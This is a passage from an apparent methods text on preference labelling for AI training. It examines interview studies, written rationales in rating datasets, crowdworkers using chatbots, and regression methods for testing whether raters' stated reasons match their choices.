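Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, measured the effect of leading probes in an experiment. While testing a health questionnaire in Chicago, they wrote a leading probe and a neutral probe for each of 45 questions. The leading probe asked people whether they had understood the question in a particular way, which the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely. One question was about how important it is that people are judged by their own actions and not their relatives'. Its leading probe asked whether the person had thought mainly of judgments by strangers, and its neutral probe was "who were you picturing doing the judging?"

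The researchers randomly assigned each person to one type of probe and analysed 67 interviews, 41 with leading probes and 26 with neutral ones. The figures below are averages per person.

| Response to the probe | Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave it along with another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
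| Simply said no | 41.6% | not applicable |

Overall, people accepted the unlikely interpretation 45.2% of the time when the interviewer suggested it, and came up with it 22.8% of the time when the interviewer did not. The suggestion may not explain the whole gap, because recognising a thought is easier than producing it, and someone who had pictured strangers among other people might not bother to mention them. But many of the leading probes asked whether the person had thought only or mainly of the unlikely interpretation. For those probes, the first row is the fairer comparison, and it shows a fourfold difference.

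People without a bachelor's degree accepted 53% of the suggested interpretations, while people with one accepted 31%. The two groups hardly differed when the probes were neutral. The study did not record who conducted each interview, so differences between interviewers could account for part of the effect.

For preference labels, a result like this means that an interviewer can get raters to cite either substance or surface features by asking about them. Asking "Did you choose B because it was longer?" will make raters look swayed by length, while asking whether B was more accurate will make them look careful. Raters have an extra reason to agree if they think the interviewer has a say in their future work. Conrad and colleagues allow an interviewer to ask directly only to confirm something that the person has already said or implied.

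### Problems that only the interviewer sees

An interviewer can also make mistakes without asking leading questions. Conrad and Blair had eight interviewers conduct five interviews each about a 49-question questionnaire. Four were experienced and used their usual methods. The other four were less experienced and took a two-day course, which taught them to probe only when the person showed signs of trouble, such as a long silence or a changed answer, and then to describe what they had noticed and ask about it.

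The experienced group probed 4.2 times as often as the restricted group and reported 1.5 times as many problems. Only 13% of the experienced group's probes followed up a possible sign of trouble, compared with 61% of the restricted group's. Four coders then listened to all 40 recordings and judged where problems had occurred. Agreement between interviewers and coders was low, with a kappa of 0.24 for the experienced group and 0.38 for the restricted group. Coders agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the interviewers. At least one coder saw a problem at a rate of 0.42 per question asked. The rate was 0.09 for problems seen by two or more coders and 0.004 for those seen by all four, which is about 1% of the problems that any coder saw.

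Conrad and Blair acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the probing rule from the effects of experience and training. It also had no independent measure of which problems were real, so it cannot show whether the experienced interviewers invented problems or the others missed them. A 2009 study by the same pair, which Conrad summarises in *Cognitive Interviewing*, suggests that interviewers invented problems. When interviewers in either group probed beyond what people had reported, they tended to see problems that most judges did not.

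Treated as a rule, this would forbid some of the questions that interviewers most need to ask raters. More than a third of the experienced interviewers' probes asked about the meaning of a term that the person had shown no sign of misunderstanding. But a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" also shows no sign of trouble and labels pairs without hesitating, so interviewers have to ask about meaning without waiting for such a sign. They can keep the question neutral and conclude that the rater misread the term only if the rater's decisions on new pairs confirm it.

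The results also depend on who does the interviewing and analysis. Presser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Theresa DeMaio and Ashley Landreth gave three organisations the same questionnaire. Two interviewers at each organisation did five interviews apiece, using its usual methods. The problems the three organisations found overlapped only modestly. The one that found the fewest problems and agreed least with a panel of experts was also the only one that had not gone back to its recordings. With only three organisations, which differed in many other ways, this doesn't prove that relying on notes and memory caused the difference, but listening to the recordings again is an easy precaution.

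The interview findings matched the experts' judgments much more closely on which questions had problems than on what the problems were. In the 2009 study, the judges also agreed fairly well on which questions most needed repair, though they disagreed about individual reports. So if several raters struggle with the word "helpful", a researcher can be fairly confident that the word needs attention, but less confident in any one account of how they misread it.

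Some evidence suggests that problems found in interviews also occur outside them. Willis and Susan Schechter used interviews to predict how answers to five survey questions would change with better wording, then gave the original and revised versions to separate samples in field tests. According to Conrad and Blair, the results confirmed four predictions and partly confirmed the fifth. They also point out that some of the credit may belong to whoever rewrote the questions. A developer could run a similar test by giving half the raters a clearer definition of "helpful" and checking whether their labels change in the predicted direction.

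All these studies used interviews about survey questions, which take seconds to read. A rater may have read 1,200 words before choosing and so has more to forget. If anything, raters' accounts of individual choices are likely to be less reliable than the survey evidence suggests.

### How many raters to interview

Suppose a share $p$ of raters misread the criterion in the same way. Each interview has a probability $1-p$ of involving a rater who doesn't, so the chance of meeting the problem at least once in $n$ interviews is

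$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the misreading affects 10% of raters, 20 interviews will include at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. But meeting such a rater is not the same as noticing the problem. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, add a term $d$ for the chance that an interview reveals the problem when it is there:

$$P = 1 - (1 - dp)^n$$

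If interviews reveal the misreading half the time it occurs, $dp$ is 0.05 and the chance that at least one of 20 interviews reveals it falls to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. It takes 41 interviews to get back to 88%. The next table uses the same 50% detection rate.

| Share of raters affected | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 40 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
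| 20% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The 10 to 20 interviews that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest would therefore catch a common misreading fairly reliably but often miss one that affects a tenth of raters. Doubling $d$ has the same effect as doubling $p$, so including a few pairs that separate the possible meanings of "helpful" may help more than conducting ten extra interviews without them.

The formula assumes that the researcher picks raters at random and that the interviews are independent. The sample isn't random if the researcher interviews only volunteers, or only raters whom one team leader trained. An interviewer who forms an early theory about what raters get wrong makes the interviews no longer independent.

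Blair and Conrad also tested the effect of sample size. They damaged the wording of 60 survey questions, had ten interviewers conduct nine interviews each, and drew repeated samples of different sizes from the 90 interviews. The full set contained 210 distinct problems. Samples of five interviews contained 47 on average, samples of 20 contained about half, and it took 50 interviews to reach 80%. Small samples did better on the problems that experts rated as most damaging, but about a fifth of those still had less than a 50% chance of appearing in a sample of 25.

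Those numbers are a poor guide to how many interviews a rater study needs, since a rating task usually has a handful of criteria rather than 60 faulty questions. They may also overstate the number of real problems. Two coders identified the problems together, so the study didn't measure how often independent coders would have agreed, and Blair and Conrad say their model leaves out false alarms. False alarms, like real problems, become more likely to appear as interviews are added. If each interview has a 5% chance of suggesting a particular misreading that doesn't exist, 20 interviews have a 64% chance of suggesting it at least once. A researcher who runs more interviews should therefore require more evidence before believing in a problem that came up only once.

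### Why the interviews cannot give a percentage

One clear case is enough to show that a misreading exists, but it is very little evidence of how many raters share it. If 2 of 20 randomly chosen raters take "helpful" to mean "informative", the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole workforce who do so is about 1% to 32%. If none of the 20 do, the true share could still be as high as 14%, or 28% if the interviews reveal the misreading only half the time.

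A larger sample would narrow the range but would not correct the estimate. The count reflects $d$ multiplied by $p$, and Blair and Conrad note that nobody can measure the two separately. Finding a misreading in 10% of interviews could mean that 10% of raters have it and interviews always reveal it, or that 25% have it and interviews reveal it 40% of the time. Interviewers also change what they look for as they go. Two of the four experienced interviewers in the 2004 experiment said they had probed less about problems they had already discovered, which helps find new problems but makes counts of the old ones unreliable.

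To estimate what percentage of people interpret a question in a given way, researchers can turn interview findings into a closed question and ask many more people. Researchers at the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS, 2017) used findings from two rounds of interviews to write 21 such questions, and placed them in a survey directly after the items they were testing. For preference labels, a random sample of raters could see one extra question after an occasional pair: "When you chose the more helpful response, what were you mainly looking for?" The options would come from the interviews, such as useful information, comfort for the user, both equally or something else, and their order would vary by rater. Asking raters to choose among meanings is safer than asking a yes-or-no question about one of them, because people in the 2025 experiment readily agreed with the unlikely interpretations.

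## Collecting a written reason with each label

An interviewer can question a few dozen raters about a few pairs each, but a developer who wants a reason for every label has to ask raters to write it themselves, usually in a box under the choice. This costs much less than an interview, but nobody is there to ask what "more detailed" meant, and raters can type anything just to move on to the next pair. Raters can also be sincere but wrong, as Wu's participants were when they justified responses they had rejected.

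### Five formats

For the original Everest pair, where A is correct and formatted and B is wrong and plain, raters might fill in the five common formats like this.

| Format | A useful answer | An answer that takes no thought |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "B's figure is too high, I looked it up" | "A is better and more detailed" |
| Fixed list | Ticks "contains an error" for B | Ticks "accurate" for every winner |
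| A reason for each criterion | Accuracy: A, because 85 °C is wrong. Clarity: tie | "Both are clear" |
| Highlighted passages | Marks "85 °C" | Marks the first sentence |
| Criteria named before the choice | "The temperature has to be right" | "It should be accurate and helpful" |

Free text is the only format that lets raters easily give a reason the researcher did not expect. It also takes the most effort, which some people avoid. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) examined a dataset of explanations for answers to commonsense questions. The sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, was the explanation for 119 of the 1,221 questions but seemed valid for only one of them.

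Reasons that merely repeat the choice are harder to spot. *RORA* (2024) uses a scale for AI-written explanations that would also work for raters' reasons. Three people judge whether an explanation justifies the answer. If it does, they score how much it adds beyond restating the question and answer, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough. The researchers paid five cents per explanation, or about $10 an hour, which works out to about 18 seconds each.

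A fixed list of reasons is quick to fill in and easy to count, but it can suggest reasons raters would not have thought of, as a leading question does. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave raters twelve checkboxes for each response, including "Contains incorrect information" and "Contains repetitions". The boxes record the faults a rater noticed, but not which of them decided the choice. A rater who ticked "Contains incorrect information" for response B might still have chosen A for its bullet points.

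Asking for a reason on each criterion shows where a rater saw a trade-off. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had raters choose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and write two or three sentences about each. In 10.2% of 2,205 comparisons, the rater preferred different responses on different criteria, which a single label would not have shown.

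The format also requires raters to write a reason when they see no difference between the responses. They called safety a tie in 94.6% of comparisons, so they wrote nearly 2,100 explanations of why neither response was more harmful. Each comparison took 12 minutes on average, which at $25 an hour comes to $5, or $1 for each judgment and its reason, not counting the cost of review.

Highlighting requires the rater to point at particular words, so a reader can check the reason against the text. Thorough highlighting is slow. *ERASER* (2019) reports an average of 5 minutes for a film review, 21 for a longer passage with a yes-or-no question and 31 for a medical article. A rater also can't use highlighting to show that the reason was something the response left out, or the response's length.

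The order of the steps also matters. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), people marked words in five pieces of evidence about a claim, then labeled the claim, and then briefly explained their decision. Marking first makes it harder for people to pick passages to fit a label they have already chosen, but it probably also makes them read more closely. The researchers had planned to use crowdworkers, but they trained two students instead after several attempts in which people struggled to open the right link and to understand every part of the study.

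Raters can also name their criteria before they choose. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, had annotators write several criteria for each request, and three people then judged each pair of responses by a stated criterion. A rater can't have invented a criterion to justify a choice if it was written before the choice. But the criterion records only what the rater was supposed to apply. Someone who has just written "the temperature has to be right" may still choose a response for its bullet points.

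### How current datasets collect reasons

NVIDIA has released two large sets of human-written reasons. For the earlier one, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters wrote their reasons in a free-text box with very little guidance. The reasons averaged four sentences.

The rules for HelpSteer3-Preference are much stricter. Raters first write 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response, then 10 to 50 words on why they prefer one. The preference reason must open with a set phrase stating which response is better and by how much. It must not be vague, contain grammatical errors or use the first person, as in "I think that...". These rules make the text easier to train on, but less useful for finding out how a rater decided, because raters who can't write "I noticed" or "I wasn't sure" have to describe the response instead of their own thinking.

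*HelpSteer3* (2025), a related dataset, tests whether written feedback is usable by having separate annotators edit the response to address it. They can do this only if the feedback is specific, but even specific feedback may not give the real reason for the rater's judgment.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected reasons for a different kind of judgment, namely whether an AI agent operating a computer had completed its task. Three annotators independently judged each recording of the agent and wrote down their reasoning. Two senior reviewers then read the reasoning together and settled any split verdicts.

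| Dataset | Raters | Review | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 per pair | Removal of outlying labels and disputed pairs | Kappa 0.49 before removal, 0.88 after |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 per pair, from over 6,400 people | Removal of outlying labels and disputed pairs | Kappa 0.89 after removal |
| PRIMEAPE | 1 per comparison, from a team of 15 | The team's lead or another rater checks each submission | Not measurable |
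| OSReward | 3 per recording, from a team of 6 | Senior reviewers settle split verdicts | Unanimous on 75% |
| Omni-Reward | 3 per pair | Removal of 23% of items for invalid criteria, then 15% for conflicting preferences | Not comparable, because conflicts were grounds for removal |

The high kappas in the NVIDIA datasets are weak evidence of how well raters agree. Suppose five raters score a pair from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), and give −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The procedure keeps the three closest scores, 1, 1 and 2, and records that B is slightly better. It drops the two raters who clearly preferred A, so agreement among the remaining scores is bound to be high. This may be a sensible way to clean training data, but a researcher would most want to hear from the raters it discards.

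For OSReward, Sun and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed on 83.3% of verdicts. They also report a "calibrated" value of 0.797 for Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. With only two possible verdicts, 83.3% agreement can't produce an ordinary alpha above 0.67, so the rest comes from the calibration.

PRIMEAPE has only one rater per comparison, which makes some of its results hard to interpret. Raters called naturalness a tie in 95.1% of French comparisons and 2.5% of Hindi ones. The Hindi responses may have differed in naturalness far more often than the French ones, or the raters for the two languages may have understood "natural" differently. A second rater for each comparison would have helped separate these explanations.

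### Counting what the reasons mention

In the HelpSteer2-Preference study, Wang and colleagues had an AI model classify the raters' reasons, and it classified 61.4% as discussing correctness and only 5.9% as discussing style. Wang and colleagues took how rarely the reasons mentioned style as a sign that their guidelines had focused raters on substance.

I doubt the count shows this. "Style" meant qualities such as friendliness, humor and persuasiveness, while length was a separate category that appeared in 23.6% of the reasons. Raters also had guidelines that put instruction following and correctness first, so a rater could cite correctness by repeating them. And a surface feature can influence people who never mention it, as the position of the stockings did.

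The reasons raters give clearly depend on their instructions. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 38.0% of the reasons for coding tasks contained words about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general tasks. Wang and colleagues think this is because raters were instructed in the coding guidelines to check whether the code had enough comments. The word limit probably matters too. Words about correctness appeared in 67.7% of the longer reasons from 2024 but only 49.4% of the shorter ones from 2025, perhaps because raters with less space left things out.

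Even the counts can be wrong. The 2024 paper applied the same word list to reasons from the same dataset but reported 12.9% for correctness instead of 67.7%. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since the AI model found correctness in 61.4% of the reasons.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the disagreements that filtering normally removes in *Diverging Preferences*. They used individual labels from HelpSteer2, the ratings dataset behind HelpSteer2-Preference, and from MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or a slight difference.

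The researchers read 100 disagreements from each dataset to develop a list of causes. Three of them then independently coded 50 more from each, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A disagreement could have several causes. Excluding disagreements over refusals, the most common causes were as follows.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
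| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from differing preferences rather than mistakes. This matters for training because a reward model that learns only the majority choice will predict a clear preference for one response even where people are divided. In their tests, standard reward models did this even when trained on every rater's label.

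But the researchers came up with these explanations without asking the raters. In one MultiPref pair, one response takes 356 words to say whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the other takes 53. This counts as a disagreement about length whether the raters who chose the long answer wanted its detail or were swayed by its length alone. The study is good evidence that raters often split when responses differ in length or formatting, but much weaker evidence that those splits are only a matter of taste.

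### Whether writing a reason improves the label

The best evidence that asking for a reason makes labels more reliable comes from research on search engines. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid crowdworkers to judge how relevant web pages were to a search. Some had to copy a short passage from the page to support their judgment. Across about 10,000 judgments, those who supplied a passage were more reliable, and once they had some experience, they took no longer than the others. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) reported the same benefits in a fuller account, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*.

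It is less clear why this helped. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) notes that past research found workers judged relevance better when they had to justify their judgments, and also when they had limited time. If both are true, justifications may help mainly by keeping people attentive, rather than by making them think for longer.

Asking for reasons can also make judgments worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from 1st to 44th out of 45. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation with the trained tasters' judgments was 0.11 for students who gave reasons and 0.55 for those who didn't. Wilson and Schooler argued that people don't know exactly why they like a jam, so when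 asked, they think of features that are easy to put into words and then adjust their ratings to match.

The tasks differ in whether people can point to what matters. A worker who has to find a supporting passage will notice if there isn't one, but someone tasting jam can't point to the part that makes it taste good. Asking for reasons should therefore help with the Everest pair, because the rater has to look at the temperature. It is riskier for a poem or a message of condolence, where raters can cite practical advice more easily than warmth.

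Newer work has not settled the matter for preference labels. Sun and colleagues say that writing out the reasoning discourages snap judgments, but all their annotators did this, so they had no comparison group. When reviewers later re-examined 373 of the hardest recordings, they found 18 with the wrong label. The NVIDIA datasets and PRIMEAPE also required reasons from everyone.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve AI judges' verdicts with and without written reasons. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to predicting A, B and ties correctly. Asking for reasons raised the average score by 1.4 points when a judge assessed all five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 when the judge assessed them separately. When assessing all the criteria at once, the three judges that most often failed to give a usable verdict gained 7.0 points, partly because they produced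 more usable verdicts, while six of the other nine got worse. Because the judges were all AI models, these results don't show how asking for reasons would affect human raters.

A developer could test whether requiring written reasons improves the labels by randomly assigning half the raters to write them while all the raters judge the same crossed pairs. If the raters who write reasons choose the correct plain response more often, the requirement improves the labels. But, as with Hosking and colleagues' error checklist, those labels would no longer show how raters judge when they don't have to write reasons.

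### Training models on reasons

Reasons can improve a trained model even if they had nothing to do with the rater's choice. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had a language model explain, after the fact, why the chosen response in each pair was better. They then added the explanation to direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant directly on the labels. In simplified form, the penalty for each pair is

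$$-\log P(\text{choice}) - \gamma \log P(\text{reason} \mid \text{request, responses, choice})$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the choice badly. The second penalises the model for assigning low probability to the given reason, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty. Two versions of a model that predict the choice equally well can therefore receive different penalties if one predicts the reason better.

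Just and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o then compared its answers with those of a version without preference training. On one dataset, the model trained on labels alone needed 9,000 pairs to reach a win rate of about 60%. The model trained with reasons as well needed only 3,000, and eventually passed 66%. Its answers were also much shorter, with an average length of 364 against 2,021 by the paper's measure, so the reasons seem to have kept it from learning that longer is better.

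The reasons did have to fit the responses. A model trained on reasons shuffled between pairs won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons, and a model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%.

The explanations did not have to be anyone's real reasons. In UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, GPT-4 had scored the responses, so the explanations could not have captured a human rater's thinking. The paper's mathematical argument requires a reason to be informative about which response won and to contain little irrelevant information, but it does not require the reason to have influenced the person who chose.

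To see why this works, suppose a rater picks the formatted Everest answer for its bold type, and an AI tool then writes that A gives the correct temperature. A model trained on the label alone could learn to use bold type. The explanation steers the model toward the temperature, which is a better thing to learn than the rater's actual reason. However, anyone who read the dataset to learn how raters judge would conclude that this rater had checked the facts.

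Human-written reasons don't always help. Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2-Preference data to train one model to write out a rater's reason and then name the better response, and another to only name the better response. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two responses, the first scored 88.1 and the second scored 90.0. The first model had to write a reason before every verdict, which is a harder task than the one Just and colleagues gave their model, and the training set had only about 6,600 pairs. Wang and colleagues caution that a larger or more structured set of reasons could give a different result.

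### Reasons that raters get from AI tools

A rater can also paste both responses into a chatbot and ask it to write the reason. HelpSteer3-Preference and PRIMEAPE forbid this, but we can't tell from the rule alone how many raters follow it.

Studies of other online writing tasks suggest that many raters would use AI to help write their reasons. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used AI to summarise medical abstracts, based on a sample of only a few dozen people. A larger follow-up by Veselovsky and other colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this roughly in half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and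 Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using AI to help answer open-ended questions. None of these figures is for preference labelling, where raters often have more training and closer supervision. AI tools have also become much easier to use since 2023.

Veselovsky and colleagues detected AI use by combining a classifier trained on their own task with a record of workers' typing and pasting. A long reason that appears in a single paste is suspicious, although some people draft their answers elsewhere. A record of typing won't identify someone who retypes a chatbot's answer. A reason of 10 to 50 words gives a classifier little text to analyze, and the HelpSteer3-Preference rules make detection harder because a reason with a set opening, perfect grammar and no first person looks much the same whoever wrote it.

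Ordinary attention checks no longer offer much protection against AI-generated answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of them.

Checking whether the reasons make sense won't reliably catch AI use either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the reasons that AI judges had written and asked which response each one favored. Even when a judge's choice differed from the human label, readers identified that choice from 87% of the reasons. A rater can likewise use a chatbot to write a clear reason for whichever response they have already picked.

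A short follow-up interview is harder to fake than a written reason. Soon after the rater submits a label, with labels chosen at random, an interviewer can show them the same two responses on a shared screen and ask where the problem they wrote about appears. A rater who wrote that response B gave the wrong temperature should be able to find it in a few seconds. A rater who can't may have used a chatbot to write the reason or may have forgotten, so a single failure proves little. Repeated failures would be a good reason to stop treating that rater's written reasons as their own.

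## Testing stated reasons against what raters do

A rater who can point to the wrong temperature in response B may still have picked A for its bullet points and noticed the error only while writing the rationale. Testing the stated reason requires evidence that doesn't depend on the rater's account, such as the rater's other choices or a record of what they read.

A rater's stated reason implies a prediction about their other choices, so researchers can test it against those choices. For example, if raters choose on accuracy alone, they will pick the accurate response just as often when it is shorter as when it is longer.

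### Fitting weights to choices

Crossed pairs, where the better substance sometimes comes with the less attractive surface, make it possible to measure how far raters depart from that prediction. The usual formula is

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \sigma(b_s\,\Delta\text{substance} + b_f\,\Delta\text{surface}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each response's score split into two parts. If accuracy is the substance, Δsubstance is 1 when only A is accurate, −1 when only B is, and 0 otherwise. If length is the surface feature, Δsurface is 1 when A is longer, −1 when B is longer, and 0 when they are equally long. Researchers use software to find the weights $b_s$ and $b_f$ that best fit the raters' choices. A weight of zero means the property made no difference. Researchers can also add a constant to account for any habit raters have of choosing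 the response on the left.

Ordinary preference data often can't separate the weight raters give to quality from the weight they give to length, because the better response also tends to be longer. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* describes the same problem in older research on judgment, where different measures of a cue's importance often gave conflicting results when the cues were correlated.

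### A worked example

Suppose a group of raters judges 400 crossed pairs. The accurate response is the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half.

| The accurate response is | Raters choose it | Odds | Log of the odds | In the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 86% | 6.14 | 1.82 | $b_s + b_f$ |
| Shorter | 58% | 1.38 | 0.32 | $b_s - b_f$ |

The accuracy weight is the average of the two logs, 1.07, and the length weight is half the difference between them, 0.75. Two weights can always reproduce two percentages exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. But the formula predicts that raters will choose the accurate response 74% of the time when both are equally long, and the longer one 68% of the time when both are equally accurate. Researchers can test those predictions with pairs that differ in only one property.

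Suppose that raters cite only accuracy in nine in ten of their written rationales. Changing which response was longer changed how often raters chose the accurate one by 28 percentage points, so at least 28% of the judgments would have gone the other way if the lengths had been reversed. At most 10% of the rationales mention anything besides accuracy, so in at least 18% of the judgments, length made the difference and the rater cited only accuracy. The calculation can't identify which judgments those were.

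The accuracy weight is well above zero, which is evidence that the raters care about accuracy. It doesn't show that accuracy matters more to them than length in general, because the weights depend on how the researcher built the pairs. A subtler factual error would have produced a smaller accuracy weight.

The raters may even care only about accuracy and use length to guess at it. Suppose they know the right answer to half the questions. On those, they choose the accurate response 95% of the time when it is longer and 93% when it is shorter. On the rest, they can't tell which response is right, so they pick the longer one 77% of the time. The averages are exactly 86% and 58%. This might be a sensible strategy outside the experiment, because longer responses often are better.

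A very different group of raters would produce the same averages. If 28% of raters always picked the longer response, and the rest ignored length and picked the accurate one 81% of the time, the averages would again be 86% and 58%. A developer would want to retrain or replace the raters who always pick the longer response, whereas raters who are guessing need time or tools to check facts.

To tell these cases apart, the researcher can give a random half of the raters a verified answer alongside each pair. If raters were using length as a sign of accuracy, the length weight should fall toward zero for that half. If it does not fall, those raters like longer responses for some other reason, or think the task calls for them. Fitting each rater separately would also identify those who always choose by length, but it takes a lot of data. With 400 independent judgments, the 95% confidence interval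 for the length weight runs from about 0.50 to 0.99. With 100 judgments from one rater at the same rates, it would run from 0.26 to 1.23, and with 40 it would include zero.

### What judgment researchers found

Psychologists have fitted weights like these for decades and call the method policy capturing. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace much of this research to Hammond's use of the lens model. In that model, a judge infers a quality they can't observe directly from cues they can see, much as a rater might infer accuracy from length. In a policy-capturing study, the researcher collects many judgments of cases with varying cues, estimates each cue's weight by regression and compares these weights with the ones the judge reports.

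Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, updated the method to need fewer choices. In each of two sessions a day or two apart, 239 people made 14 choices, each among three imaginary homes. They then divided 100 points among six attributes, such as commute and mortgage, to show how much each had counted. On average across the attributes, the stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices correlated at 0.54 in the first session and 0.53 in the second.

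Morris and colleagues found much higher correlations for homes, but they tested whether each person's reports ranked the attributes correctly. Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether people who reported giving an attribute more weight than other people did really gave it more.

The fitted weights were also less stable than the stated ones, with a correlation between sessions of 0.47 compared with 0.76. Two measures that unreliable could hardly correlate with each other above 0.60, even if everyone had perfect self-knowledge. The limit within a single session may be higher, because Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of the instability to people choosing differently the second time rather than to errors in the method. Still, a low correlation in a study like this is partly due to the regression, not just to poor self-knowledge. The stated weights from the first session correctly predicted 81.5%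 of choices in the second, and the fitted weights predicted 83.6%, compared with 33% for guessing.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), researchers recorded which information 30 British family doctors selected while making prescribing decisions. The doctors' ratings of how much each item had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had selected, but not the weights estimated from their decisions. This suggests that doctors know how much attention they paid to each piece of information rather than how much it affected their decisions. If raters are similar, someone who spends a long time on the figures in two responses may sincerely report choosing on accuracy even if length decided the choice.

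A rater's stated reasons can be accurate even when they don't match a regression on the rater's choices. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that studies of self-insight compare two attempts to describe how a judge decides, one by a statistician and one by the judge, and either can fail. For example, a rater might reject any response with a factual error and use length only to break ties. That rater could describe the rule perfectly and still appear to contradict the regression, because the regression assumes that raters add up weighted factors.

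A formula that predicts a rater's choices well doesn't necessarily describe how the rater made them. According to The Brunswik Society Newsletter (2021), hundreds of studies have found such models useful even when they don't match the mental process behind the judgments. Researchers can also show judges the weights fitted to their own judgments. The newsletter describes this as much more effective for learning complex tasks than telling people only how their judgments turned out. A developer could do the same for raters who don't realise how often they choose the longer response.

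The same caution applies to AI judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits a model that predicts each judge's overall verdicts from its verdicts on separate attributes, and notes that the model's weights describe the judge's behavior rather than its internal computation. The weights were very stable for each judge, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99 between halves of the data. Human raters rarely provide enough judgments to estimate weights this reliably.

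### Stated priorities in a large ratings dataset

Chen and colleagues compared stated priorities with ratings in PRISM. Before rating any responses, participants scored the importance of seven attributes, including whether responses were factual and informative, creative or safe. The researchers built a text measure for each attribute and tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave more credit to responses that scored high on its measure. On average, they detected no such pattern.

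The text measures may be the problem. The one for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, so a response that gives 85 °C for the boiling point on Everest scores the same as one that gives 70 °C. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of how well each AI model did on each attribute, the expected pattern appeared. People who gave an attribute higher priority gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. These opinions may have worked better because averaging over many people and responses made them less noisy, because they were closer to what participants meant, or both.

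The basic test can therefore give misleading results when it relies on easily computed measures of substance. If researchers use word count to measure accuracy, careful raters can appear to ignore accuracy. Using edited pairs of responses with expert-checked answers avoids this problem.

Participants also rated their chosen response on each attribute and rated how much that attribute had influenced their choice. These stated reasons were closely associated with how participants perceived the response (a standardised association of 0.55), but had associations of less than 0.05 with measured features such as length. Participants tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative. Length may have helped create that impression, but the data aren't enough to confirm this. Longer responses may really have been more informative, and participants gave their perceptions and reasons at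 the same time.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably predict the weight they gave length. An interviewer who wants to know about length may therefore learn more by asking what a rater would change in a response than by asking how much the rater values helpfulness.

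PRISM contains too few ratings per person to check whether an individual's stated reasons match their ratings. Participants had a median of six conversations, and weights fitted to two random halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average. Their stated reasons were much more consistent, correlating at 0.55 to 0.76 across the same halves.

### Following what raters read

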